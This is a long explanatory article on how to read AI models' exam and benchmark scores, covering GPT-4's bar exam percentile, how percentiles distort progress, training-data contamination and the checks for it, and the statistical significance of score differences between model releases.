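The percentiles that Martínez reports imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, or 0.3 standard deviations, and 62% of a bell curve lies below that point. To estimate the rank among people who passed, he removed everyone with a score under 270, the most common pass mark. That takes out the bottom 31% of first-timers and leaves 69%. GPT-4 outscored 62% of the original group, so it outscored 31 of the remaining 69, which is 45%. (The article's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but in its table that figure belongs to a score of 300.)

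The weakest of these estimates places GPT-4's essays at the 15th percentile among candidates who passed. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, which assumes that they all failed, although a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weaker essays. He calls this assumption implausible but argues that the resulting errors on the two halves offset each other. However, GPT-4's essay score of 140 is so close to the cut-off that only candidates who scored between 135 and 140 are counted below it. If that score was right, GPT-4's true rank was probably somewhat higher than the 15th percentile.

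### Checking the score itself

Martínez also checked whether GPT-4's score of 298 was accurate. For the multiple-choice half of the exam, he repeated the original experiment, which had 18 runs covering two prompts and three temperatures. He added two temperatures and ran every combination five times, for a total of 50 runs. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, compared with 75.7% in the original. Neither the temperature nor the choice of prompt made a significant difference.

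More drastic changes to the prompt did affect the score. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the questions right when Martínez simply asked it to answer, and 79.5% when he used the best settings from his earlier runs and several worked examples. Those results correspond to scaled scores of about 150 and 164, which would be at the 48th and 82nd percentiles among candidates who passed. An increase of 8.6 percentage points in correct answers therefore raised the percentile by 34 points.

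Martínez did not mark the essays again, but he found three departures from official practice. Official examiners have detailed guidelines for each question, while Katz and colleagues had only sample answers from Maryland, and the marks those answers received are unknown. Official examiners are also trained to mark the exam, and the two markers did not report having such training. Official examiners begin by all marking the same 30 essays, without knowing who wrote them, until they agree on what each mark means. The two markers apparently knew which model had written each essay, although the colleagues who checked samples did not. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official process.

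These problems cast much more doubt on GPT-4's rank than on its pass. Its score of 298 is 28 points above the most common pass mark, and Martínez agrees that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong for it to have failed. But nine fewer points on the written half, equivalent to little more than a quarter of a mark out of 6, would have lowered its essay percentile from the 42nd to the 24th among first-time candidates, and from the 48th to the 31st among July candidates.

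### The original researchers' reply

Martínez first circulated his analysis in May 2023, and two of the original researchers, Katz and Bommarito, rejected his conclusion. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reports that they stood by the 90th percentile and called it conservative, because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic. Anecdotal evidence suggested that law students had learned less during the pandemic, so GPT-4 might rank even higher among later candidates. OpenAI responded to the published article by referring to an appendix of its technical report, according to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. The relevant line names the organisations that ran the exam but gives no source for the percentile.

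Neither of Katz and Bommarito's reasons answers the main objection, which is that most February candidates have failed before. The July chart that Martínez used dates from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic, yet it puts GPT-4 at only about the 68th percentile. Higher essay marks would raise GPT-4's rank in every group, not just among February candidates. Katz and Bommarito are more convincing when they say that their draft focused on the overall score and mentioned the percentile only in a footnote. Their main conclusion, that GPT-4 passed, does not depend on the percentile.

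The February figure is a fair estimate of where GPT-4 would have ranked in one sitting in one state, but it does not support OpenAI's broader claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test-takers. The July figure is a better basis for a claim that broad. The figure for first-timers has the further advantage of not counting people again each time they retake the exam. For claims about lawyers, the right group is the people who passed. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports that Martínez prefers comparing GPT-4 with first-timers or with those who passed, depending on the purpose.

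Martínez pointed out that even the comparison with people who passed is flawed, because candidates gain nothing from scoring well above the pass mark and many may not try to. He compared them to someone who has to run a mile in seven minutes for a military fitness test and sees little reason to train for a faster time. GPT-4's rank among people who passed may therefore be higher than it would be if they had all tried for the highest possible score.

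GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5, whose score of 213 was at or below the 2nd percentile in all four groups. But the same 85-point gain amounts to 88 percentile points among February candidates, 67 among July candidates, 60 among first-timers and 45 among those who passed.

### Equal gains in marks, unequal gains in rank

Percentiles can give a distorted picture of progress even when the group of candidates stays the same, because scores cluster in the middle of the scale. The table below shows this for 1,000 candidates whose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 15, as in Case's example.

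| Scaled score | Candidates with a lower score | Increase for the last 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | |
| 110 | 23 | 22 |
| 125 | 159 | 136 |
| 140 | 500 | 341 |
| 155 | 841 | 341 |
| 170 | 977 | 136 |
| 185 | 999 | 22 |

Suppose four successive models score 125, 140, 155 and 170. Each improves on the last by 15 points, but their percentiles are the 16th, 50th, 84th and 98th. On a graph of the percentiles, progress would appear to slow sharply with the fourth model. If the models had instead scored 95, 110, 125 and 140, the graph would show almost no progress at first and then a sudden leap.

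How much one more point raises a model's percentile depends on how many candidates have similar scores. On this curve, one more point near the mean takes a model past about 2.7% of candidates, while one more point at 170 takes it past less than 0.4%. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes about four points, but moving from the 89th to the 99th takes more than 16.

GPT-4's 85-point gain on the bar exam took it across the crowded middle of the distribution. Another 85 points would bring it to 383, close to the maximum of 400, but from the 62nd percentile it could rise by at most 38 percentile points. This also weakens one of Martínez's reasons for being suspicious of OpenAI's figure, which is that GPT-4 gained 80 percentile points on the bar exam by OpenAI's estimate and far fewer on the LSAT. Percentile gains depend on where the older model started as well as on how much the newer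 one improved, so they can differ between exams even if the improvement in ability was similar.

Over longer periods, the candidates change too. The new bar exam that some states introduced in July 2026 has an official figure called "Percent Below", the percentage of candidates nationally at the same sitting who scored lower. Schwartz (2026), in *The Testing Column*, warns that it is unsuitable for comparing sittings or inferring trends, since the same scaled score can rank very differently in February and July. Similarly, a language model that repeats its predecessor's score can have a different percentile simply because different people took the exam. To measure progress, it is better to compare scaled scores, or at least to rank both models against the same group.

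### Grade bands and pass marks

On some exams, results are too coarse for an exact percentile. American AP exams, for example, have only five grades, and everyone with the same grade is tied. GPT-4 got a 2 in both AP English Language and AP English Literature, which put it somewhere between the 14th and 44th percentiles in Language and between the 8th and 22nd in Literature. GPT-3.5 had the same grades, so GPT-4 could have overtaken almost a third of the students in English Language without any change in the reported result.

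A small gain in marks can also produce a large jump in percentile if it lifts a model into a higher grade. OpenAI described its percentiles as the lower end of the possible range, so a model that improved from a 2 to a 3 in English Language would move from the 14th percentile to the 44th, even if it had gained only one mark.

A pass mark reduces the scale to two results. ChatGPT scored 213 on the bar exam, and it could have gained 46 points and still failed in every state that uses the exam. With another 14 points, it would have passed in all of them.

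The German medical exams show how this can exaggerate a difference between models. In *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, GPT-3.5 passed one of three papers and GPT-4 passed all three. But GPT-3.5's overall score was just 15 correct answers short of the pass mark. GPT-4's lead of 27 percentage points was real and large, but the number of passes is a poor measure of it.

A pass is also a poor guide to a candidate's rank. On the Illinois charts that Martínez used, a score of 270 was at the 58th percentile in February and the 37th in July. If 270 is the pass mark, a February candidate can outscore more than half of the group and still fail, while a July candidate can pass at the 40th percentile.

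## Test questions in the training data

Every language model has a training cutoff, the date when its developer stopped collecting text for it. Anything published before that date may be in the training data, including exam questions and their answers. A model trained on a question may recall the answer instead of working it out. This contamination matters most when comparing releases, because the newer model usually has a later cutoff and its training data may include tests published too late to be in the older model's.

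Poland's chamber of physicians published the country's medical board exams on 3 April 2023. As *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) explains, GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot could not have learned from them, because its training data ended in September 2021. A later snapshot's training data ran to December 2023. That data probably did not include the official answers, which were in separate compressed files, but it may have included online discussions of the questions by candidates. Any gain between the two snapshots on these exams could therefore come partly from exposure to exam material.

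According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, so a developer who excludes the original from its training data may still include a copy.

Simple arithmetic shows how this distorts a comparison. If a model has seen a share c of the questions, its score is

score = (1 − c) × p + c × q

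where p is its success rate on questions it has not seen and q its success rate on those it has. Suppose an older model has seen nothing and scores 60%. Its successor would get 64% of unseen questions right, but it has seen 30% of the test and gets 90% of that part right. It scores 0.7 × 64 + 0.3 × 90, or about 72%. The apparent gain is 12 points, of which only four would survive on new questions.

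Exposure to test questions rarely helps two models equally, so the error rarely cancels out when their scores are compared. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of the 450 questions in a logic test overlapped with training data. Removing them changed the compared models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. Outsiders can rarely run such a check. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 models and found that the developers of only nine had released the training data or published figures on the overlap.

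### GPT-4's contamination check

To find exam questions in GPT-4's pre-training data, OpenAI first removed everything except letters and numbers from the questions and the data. It picked three random 50-character strings from each question, or took the whole question if it was shorter than that, and flagged the question if any of these strings appeared in a training document. It then recalculated each exam score without the flagged questions.

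Fifty characters without spaces is about ten words, so the check works well on near-exact copies. If a copy of a 600-character question differs in a single character, each random string has only a 9% chance of including that character. The check misses the copy only if all three strings include it, which happens less than once in a thousand times. But the check will always miss a copy with at least one change in every stretch of 50 characters. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the method brittle because it would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. That is true of short arithmetic problems, which have a name or number every few words, but less so of a long case history.

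The check misses most reworded copies of test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for texts that matched test questions in substance but not in wording. They found at least one match for 76% of the programming-contest problems in a Codeforces test set and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. GPT-4's method caught 6.5% of the matching pairs for Codeforces and 0.3% for MBPP. Together, all the methods they tried caught 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

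False alarms happen because OpenAI matched only the question and any accompanying text, ignoring the answer. If half of a long question is a famous passage, at least one of the three strings has a better than 80% chance of falling inside it. The check would then flag the question even if the training data contained the passage but not the rest of the question. This is probably why it flagged 92% of the AP English Literature exam, which quotes published poems and prose. OpenAI acknowledged both kinds of error. It did not check the post-training data, which it considered unlikely to contain any particular question because the dataset was so small.

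The check flagged nothing in the bar exam. On other tests, GPT-4 sometimes did better on the flagged questions and sometimes worse:

| Test | Questions | Flagged | Score on flagged questions | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature, multiple choice | 55 | 82% | 76% | 60% |
| LSAT, multiple choice | 100 | 39% | 64% | 84% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 35% | 71% | 88% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 19% | 73% | 75% |
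| AP Macroeconomics, multiple choice | 30 | 13% | 100% | 73% |

Without the questions flagged as contaminated, GPT-4's LSAT score would have been 169 instead of 163. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on its overall results.

### What the LSAT figures leave open

On the LSAT, GPT-4 answered 25 of the 39 flagged questions correctly and 51 of the other 61. The flagged questions were probably harder, since seeing a question is unlikely to make a model worse at it.

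GPT-4's accuracy varied widely across the question types on the LSAT of that time. *Lost in the Logic* (2024) tested it on the exam's logic games, puzzles about arranging people or things under a set of rules, and it solved only about a third. If GPT-4 gets a third of the logic games right and 90% of everything else, and logic games make up 18 of the 39 flagged questions but only five of the other 61, it would score 64% on the flagged questions and 85% on the rest even if exposure had no effect. If 22 of the flagged questions were logic games, its expected score on them without exposure would be 58%, so an actual score of 64% would include a six-point benefit from exposure. OpenAI's figures do not break the flagged questions down by type, so they are compatible with either case. Errors in the flags make the comparison even less reliable, because missed copies are counted among the supposedly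 clean questions.

To isolate the effect of exposure, researchers need results on the same question with and without it. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 four-option programming tasks, each with a correct answer that depended on a secret fact. Singh trained one copy of a model on the secrets for half the tasks and another copy on the secrets for the other half, so each task was familiar to only one copy. Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Exposure added 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language, and almost as much when Singh reworded the tasks.

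So exposure can raise scores even if the wording changes. But these figures cannot be used to correct exam scores, because Singh's training data repeated each secret 32 times and the models could not work out the answers, whereas a model can solve many exam questions it has not seen.

### Before and after the cutoff

Sorting questions by date is a way to check for test questions in the training data without searching it. Narayanan and Kapoor reported Horace He's finding that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. When they tried problems from different parts of 2021, GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. Its training data ended that month. A rise in difficulty is unlikely to explain such a change within a week. Given only a problem's title, GPT-4 could also produce a link to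 the contest it came from.

This is strong evidence of memorisation, but only for programming problems. Memorisation did not inflate OpenAI's own Codeforces result, which was very poor and used recent problems. Narayanan and Kapoor could not repeat the experiment on professional exams because they knew of no clean way to sort those questions by date. They suspected that only the bar exam had been new to GPT-4, which was half right. Katz and colleagues took the written questions from July 2022, ten months after the training cutoff, but the multiple-choice questions came from past exams.

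Later studies used exams held every year. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 0.338 on the 2023 JEE Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance exam, and 0.396 on exams from earlier years. The gap is small, and part of it may reflect difficulty, since the 2017 exam was easier and raised the earlier average.

*MathArena* (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American school mathematics contest. It adjusted for differences in difficulty using the scores of human contestants at the same percentile in each year. Many models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 exam than expected from the human results, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, did about 40% better. A newer model's lead on an old exam can therefore come mostly from its later training cutoff.

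The effect was smaller on JEE Advanced two years after GPT-4's test. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) tested models on 190 questions from the May 2025 exam and compared their scores with those on the 2019 to 2024 exams. GPT-5 scored 5.3% lower on the 2025 exam, OpenAI's o3 4.7% lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.3% lower, while open models did about as well as on the earlier exams. The leading models still led the open ones by 28 to 37 points, so memorisation explains little of the gap.

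Comparisons based on forecasting questions can be badly wrong when models may have seen the answers in training. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that models were between 5 and 26 points more accurate about events decided before their training cutoff. Cloud-based models led locally run ones by 35.8% on the full set of questions, but by only 8.9% on events too recent to be in any model's training data.

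Dated exams can also expose faults in contamination checks. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) used a check that asks a model to pick out a question's original wording from altered versions. For Llama 3.3, which Meta released in 2024, the check estimated that between 13.5% and 18% of questions from a 2026 exam were contaminated, almost as many as for 2015. A model cannot have seen an exam held after its release, so most of the estimate for 2015 may also consist of false positives.

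### Newly written twins

Researchers can write a new test that closely matches an old one instead of waiting for the next exam. If a model does worse on the new test, it probably benefited from having seen the old one. The classic example is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues built at the data company Scale AI (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Its 1,205 problems are modelled on GSM8k, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems.

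The method only works if the new problems are as hard as the GSM8k originals. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, and the team matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those of the originals. Volunteers asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes. Two language models that predated GSM8k or its publication also did about equally well on both sets.

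Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, and models that were more likely to generate the GSM8k questions word for word tended to have larger drops. But the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems without memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues favoured the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

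Programming tasks from 2026 show larger drops. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from an existing benchmark and slightly changes the requirements or the starting code. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reran the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changed tasks may be harder, which would explain some of these drops, and no human results are given to rule that out. The gap between the models is easier to interpret because both faced the same changes. Kimi's lead shrank by about a third, from 8.0 points to 5.5.

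### Private and regularly renewed questions

Even a carefully made public test can lose its value. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems that software engineers checked by hand. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the official fix or the task text for some problems from memory. One problem's hidden tests required a setting that the task never mentioned, but GPT-5.2 knew about it from the software's release notes. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because such gains increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark during training.

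OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It found some contamination there too, but no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI later reported that scores on the public part of that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This gain is much larger, and there is less evidence of leakage, although these problems are also public.

Questions behind a paywall are less likely to end up in training data, but they still can. Patel and colleagues used fairly new commercial mock exams for their CFA study and could not rule out that people had discussed or paraphrased the questions online. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* explains that, for the Thai bar exam study, the examiners wrote the questions and model answers themselves before collecting any responses. No model could have trained on them, although the legal code was public.

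The best evidence that recent gains are real comes from a mathematics test that changes every month. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Benchmarks* how they turn results from newly published research papers into questions and stop using each edition of their final-answer test after three months. The models have no internet access. In one year, the best score rose from just under 20% (GPT-5) to 80.6% (GPT-6.1 Sol). Some of this rise may come from an August 2026 update that gave models access to computing tools, but the same update made the questions harder.

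Models might still have seen the papers behind some questions. If that helped much, they would score higher on editions that predate their release than on later ones. Dekoninck and colleagues found that scores on the earlier and later editions were almost always very consistent. A 60-point gain is several times larger than most contamination effects that other studies have measured. In mathematics, at least, most of the past year's progress also appears on questions the models have not seen.

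### Training aimed at a test

A model can prepare for a test without cheating by training on similar problems, much as law students practise on past papers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses "benchleaking" only for cases where the test's own questions, answers or hidden marking rules enter the training data. It uses "benchmaxxing" for training that targets a particular test without including its contents, for example by generating similar questions or practising the answer format.

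OpenAI disclosed that it included some of GSM8k's separate training problems in GPT-4's pre-training, then checked that the test problems had not slipped in. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on the test, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI advised readers to treat the 92.0% as falling between the score of a model with no special preparation and that of a model trained for the test. The GPT models showed little or no drop on GSM1k, a set of new problems of the same kind, so the skill did carry over.

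Training on a test's questions may raise a model's score on that test and no others. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its score rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it had not seen. The gain on unseen questions was still 10 to 11 points when they used as few reworded questions as they estimated real training data to contain. Olmo 3 did not improve on a related test of detective stories, but this is weak evidence because its score was close to chance before and after training. However, training on reworded programming tasks raised the score on another programming test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%.

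Twin tests cannot detect narrow practice. A model that has practised one type of question will do well on the twin too, because the twin contains the same type. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting a different test from the same field.

Some leaks in 2026 were blatant. After answering a test question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model that had only been pre-trained, wrote out more questions from the same test with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the HumanEval problems this way, including a typo in one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then marked every leaked question as wrong across 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among four models, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The penalty is harsh because ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, but its original lead is not credible.

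Leaks can also appear between one release and the next. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and a hidden program checks that each voice stays within a certain range. The ranges are not in the instructions, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four when asked what its instructions were. When solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules on nine of 63, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. Knowledge of how the marking works could therefore account for part of any gain between the two models on that benchmark.

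### Exams and professional work

Narayanan and Kapoor raised a separate objection that would apply even if no questions had leaked. They pointed out that a lawyer's job does not consist of answering bar exam questions. Exams overemphasise subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and neglect practical skills that are harder to test. A model has also read so many similar questions that it can manage with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. A person who passes probably has skills that are useful at work, but it isn't safe to infer the same about a model.

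They also argued that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's real tasks. Training on exam questions, even ones entirely different from those on the test, could therefore make a model look more useful than it is. If they are right, a new exam would avoid the problem of leaked questions, but its scores could still overstate how well a model would do a lawyer's work.

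Lasik and colleagues showed how much a medical score can depend on the exam format. They removed some of the clues that multiple choice provides, for example by replacing the correct option with "None of the answers is correct" or by asking the question without any options. The best of the 21 models they tested, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones, although the researchers had found little sign of contamination. Some of that loss is expected because the new format is harder for anyone, and they did not test doctors on it. They also left out the leading commercial models. They add that a written exam covers only a small part of a doctor's work, which includes examining patients and making decisions with incomplete information.

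*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports a similar weakness on a Brazilian legal exam. Models did significantly worse on the practical second stage, which requires written argument and the formalities of real legal documents.

Exams can still be useful for comparing models. If two releases are tested on the same unseen exam, the one with the higher score is probably better at what the exam tests. To find out how much better it would be at a professional's work, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended studying professionals who use language models in their jobs.

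## How large a difference must be to exceed chance

When a newer model scores higher than an older one on an exam, the gain may be partly luck, even if neither model has seen the questions before. An exam contains only a small selection of the possible questions. A model that scores 76% on one selection might score 73% or 79% on another that is just as hard. It may also answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Evaluators can estimate how much a score is likely to vary for these reasons and judge whether a gain between two releases is too large to be luck.

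### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering each question correctly, and each answer counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The average is then p. A right answer lies 1 − p above it and a wrong answer lies p below it, so the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

If the questions are independent, their variances add up, and the number of correct answers out of n has a variance of n × p(1 − p). Dividing that number by n gives the score, and this divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error:

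SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In practice, evaluators set p to the model's score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error with every score, which few developers did at the time.

For a model that gets 76% of 200 questions right, the standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 200), or about 3 points. A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of its true value about 95% of the time, so this model's true value is probably between 70% and 82%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions. At the same accuracy, it is almost 10 points with 20 questions, as in the bar exam test of GPT-4o, and 0.6 points with 5,000.

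The formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. If a model misreads a passage, it may get every question about it wrong. Miller measured this effect with Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so DROP is only about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Level II of the CFA exam also has several questions about each case, so scores on it are probably less precise than the number of questions suggests.

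### Comparing two scores

Both scores in a comparison contain chance error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If one model scores 76% and another 80%, each on 200 questions, their standard errors are 3.0 and 2.8 points, and the standard error of the difference is 4.1. The four-point lead is about one standard error, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one as large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. That requires 1.96 standard errors, or about eight points here.

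The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 passes this test easily. On the 200 multiple-choice questions of the bar exam, the score rose from 45.1% to 75.7%. The gain of 30.6 points is 6.6 times its standard error of 4.6 points, and chance would produce such a gap less than once in a billion comparisons. Leaked questions or a prompt that suited one model better could still explain the gain.

Small gains are much harder to establish. Suppose a new model's true score is 86% and its predecessor's is 84%. The measured gain could easily be zero or four points instead of two. If the true gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the evaluator would get a significant result only half the time, because the measured gain would fall short of the true one as often as it exceeded it. For an 80% chance of a significant result (known as 80% power), the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8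 in all. The required number of questions n therefore satisfies

2.8 × √((0.84 × 0.16 + 0.86 × 0.14) / n) = 0.02

This gives about 5,000 questions for each model. The table shows how quickly the number grows as the gain shrinks:

| True gain | Questions needed per model |
|---|---|
| 10 points (80% to 90%) | 200 |
| 5 points (82.5% to 87.5%) | 800 |
| 2 points (84% to 86%) | 5,000 |
| 1 point (84.5% to 85.5%) | 20,000 |

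Few professional exams come close to 5,000 questions. The eight mock exams in the CFA study had 980 between them.

### Comparing answers question by question

These figures assume that each model answers its own set of questions. Models usually take the same test, so questions that happen to be easy raise both scores. Evaluators can remove this shared luck by comparing the models' answers to each question.

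Let b be the number of questions that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, give no information about which model is better. If the models are equally good, each of the other questions is like a coin toss that moves the difference b − c up or down by one. The variance of b − c is then the number of tosses, b + c. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives

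z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Statisticians call this McNemar's test. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

In the invented hospital example, correct answers under the same marking rose from 146 to 156 out of 200. Without pairing, that five-point gain is 1.2 standard errors. With pairing, the result depends on how often the two systems disagreed, meaning that exactly one of them was right. If they disagreed on 26 questions, the later system must have been right on 18 and the earlier one on 8, which gives a z of 1.96 and is just significant. If they disagreed on 50, the split was 30 to 20 and z is 1.4, which is not significant. The hospital can count the disagreements in its saved answers.

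Pairing can also show that a ranking means very little. On the 77-question LSAT, DeepSeek-R1 missed one question and Claude Opus 4 missed five. The result most favourable to DeepSeek is that Claude missed the same question and four others. A coin lands the same way four times in a row one time in eight, so even this case is not significant. (The formula gives a z of 2 here, but it is unreliable when b + c is so small.)

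Miller gives an invented example in which simply counting wins would mislead. One model leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions, but trails by 3.1 points on a programming test with 164 questions and by 2.7 points on MGSM. Only the mathematics difference is statistically significant when calculated with paired, clustered standard errors.

### GPT-4's medical exam in March and June 2023

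Pairing matters in a well-known case. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 the same questions from the US medical licensing exam. The score fell from 86.6% to 82.4% (82.1% in the paper's figures). The results figure gives the number of questions as 340.

With the unpaired method, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, and the drop is 1.5 standard errors. A difference that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time, so the result is not significant.

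The paired test needs b and c, which the paper does not report. It does report that 12.2% of the answers changed between the two snapshots, or about 42 of the 340. The drop of 4.2 points corresponds to about 14 questions. (The counts are approximate, because the published percentages do not all match whole numbers of 340 questions.) Now assume that every changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Then 28 questions were right only in March and 14 only in June, and

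z = (28 − 14) / √(28 + 14) = 2.16

Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time, or 4% by an exact calculation. Using the 82.1% shown in the figures, the split is 28 to 13 and z is 2.3. The drop is therefore significant, though not by much.

The assumption about the changed answers is cautious. Some answers probably changed from one wrong option to another, and those count in neither b nor c. Leaving them out would not affect the difference of 14, but it would make b + c smaller and z larger. With ten such answers, for example, z would be about 2.5. Chen and colleagues published the models' responses, so nobody has to rely on the assumption.

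The drop on the medical exam is statistically significant but could be small, since the 95% range for the true drop runs from about 0.4 to 7.8 points. The exam was also one of eight tasks that the researchers gave to two models. If nothing had changed, 16 independent comparisons at a 5% threshold would still produce at least one significant result 56% of the time. The medical result is therefore weak evidence by itself, though some of the study's other differences were far too large to be chance.

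Some answers may have changed for reasons other than the update. When Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on an opinion survey, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Such random changes add about equally to b and c, so they tend to hide a real difference rather than create one. On the medical exam, 27.9% of GPT-3.5's answers changed, but its score moved by less than a point.

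### Why one snapshot can answer differently twice

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intentional from unintentional randomness. The intentional kind comes from random sampling, which the temperature setting controls. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which makes unlikely choices very rare but leaves some randomness when two options are nearly tied.

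Setting the temperature to 0 removes the intentional randomness, but answers can still vary. Computers keep only a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000, because each result rounds back down. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for every word.

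Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how other people's requests change the order in which numbers are added. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. For speed, the software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same request can produce slightly different probabilities at different times of day. If two words are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can change which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer may differ too.

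Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed that varying results mostly don't come from processors finishing their share of the work in an unpredictable order, as engineers had often assumed. It ran the same multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time. The calculation is repeatable as long as the batch is the same, but a user has no control over the batch.

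To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 word pieces, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds in a speed test with a smaller model.

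LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted this fix. Only the server's operator can apply it, so users of commercial models generally cannot remove the variation. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities it returned kept fluctuating. They add that a provider may send successive requests to different processors, which also causes variation.

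An exam score may change little as a result. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, and an examiner would probably mark them the same. But a model that works through a problem at length has many more chances to take a different path, and some of those paths end in a different answer.

### Asking each question more than once

Evaluators can reduce this part of the error by asking each question several times and averaging the results. Miller calculates the benefit for a test whose questions are spread evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

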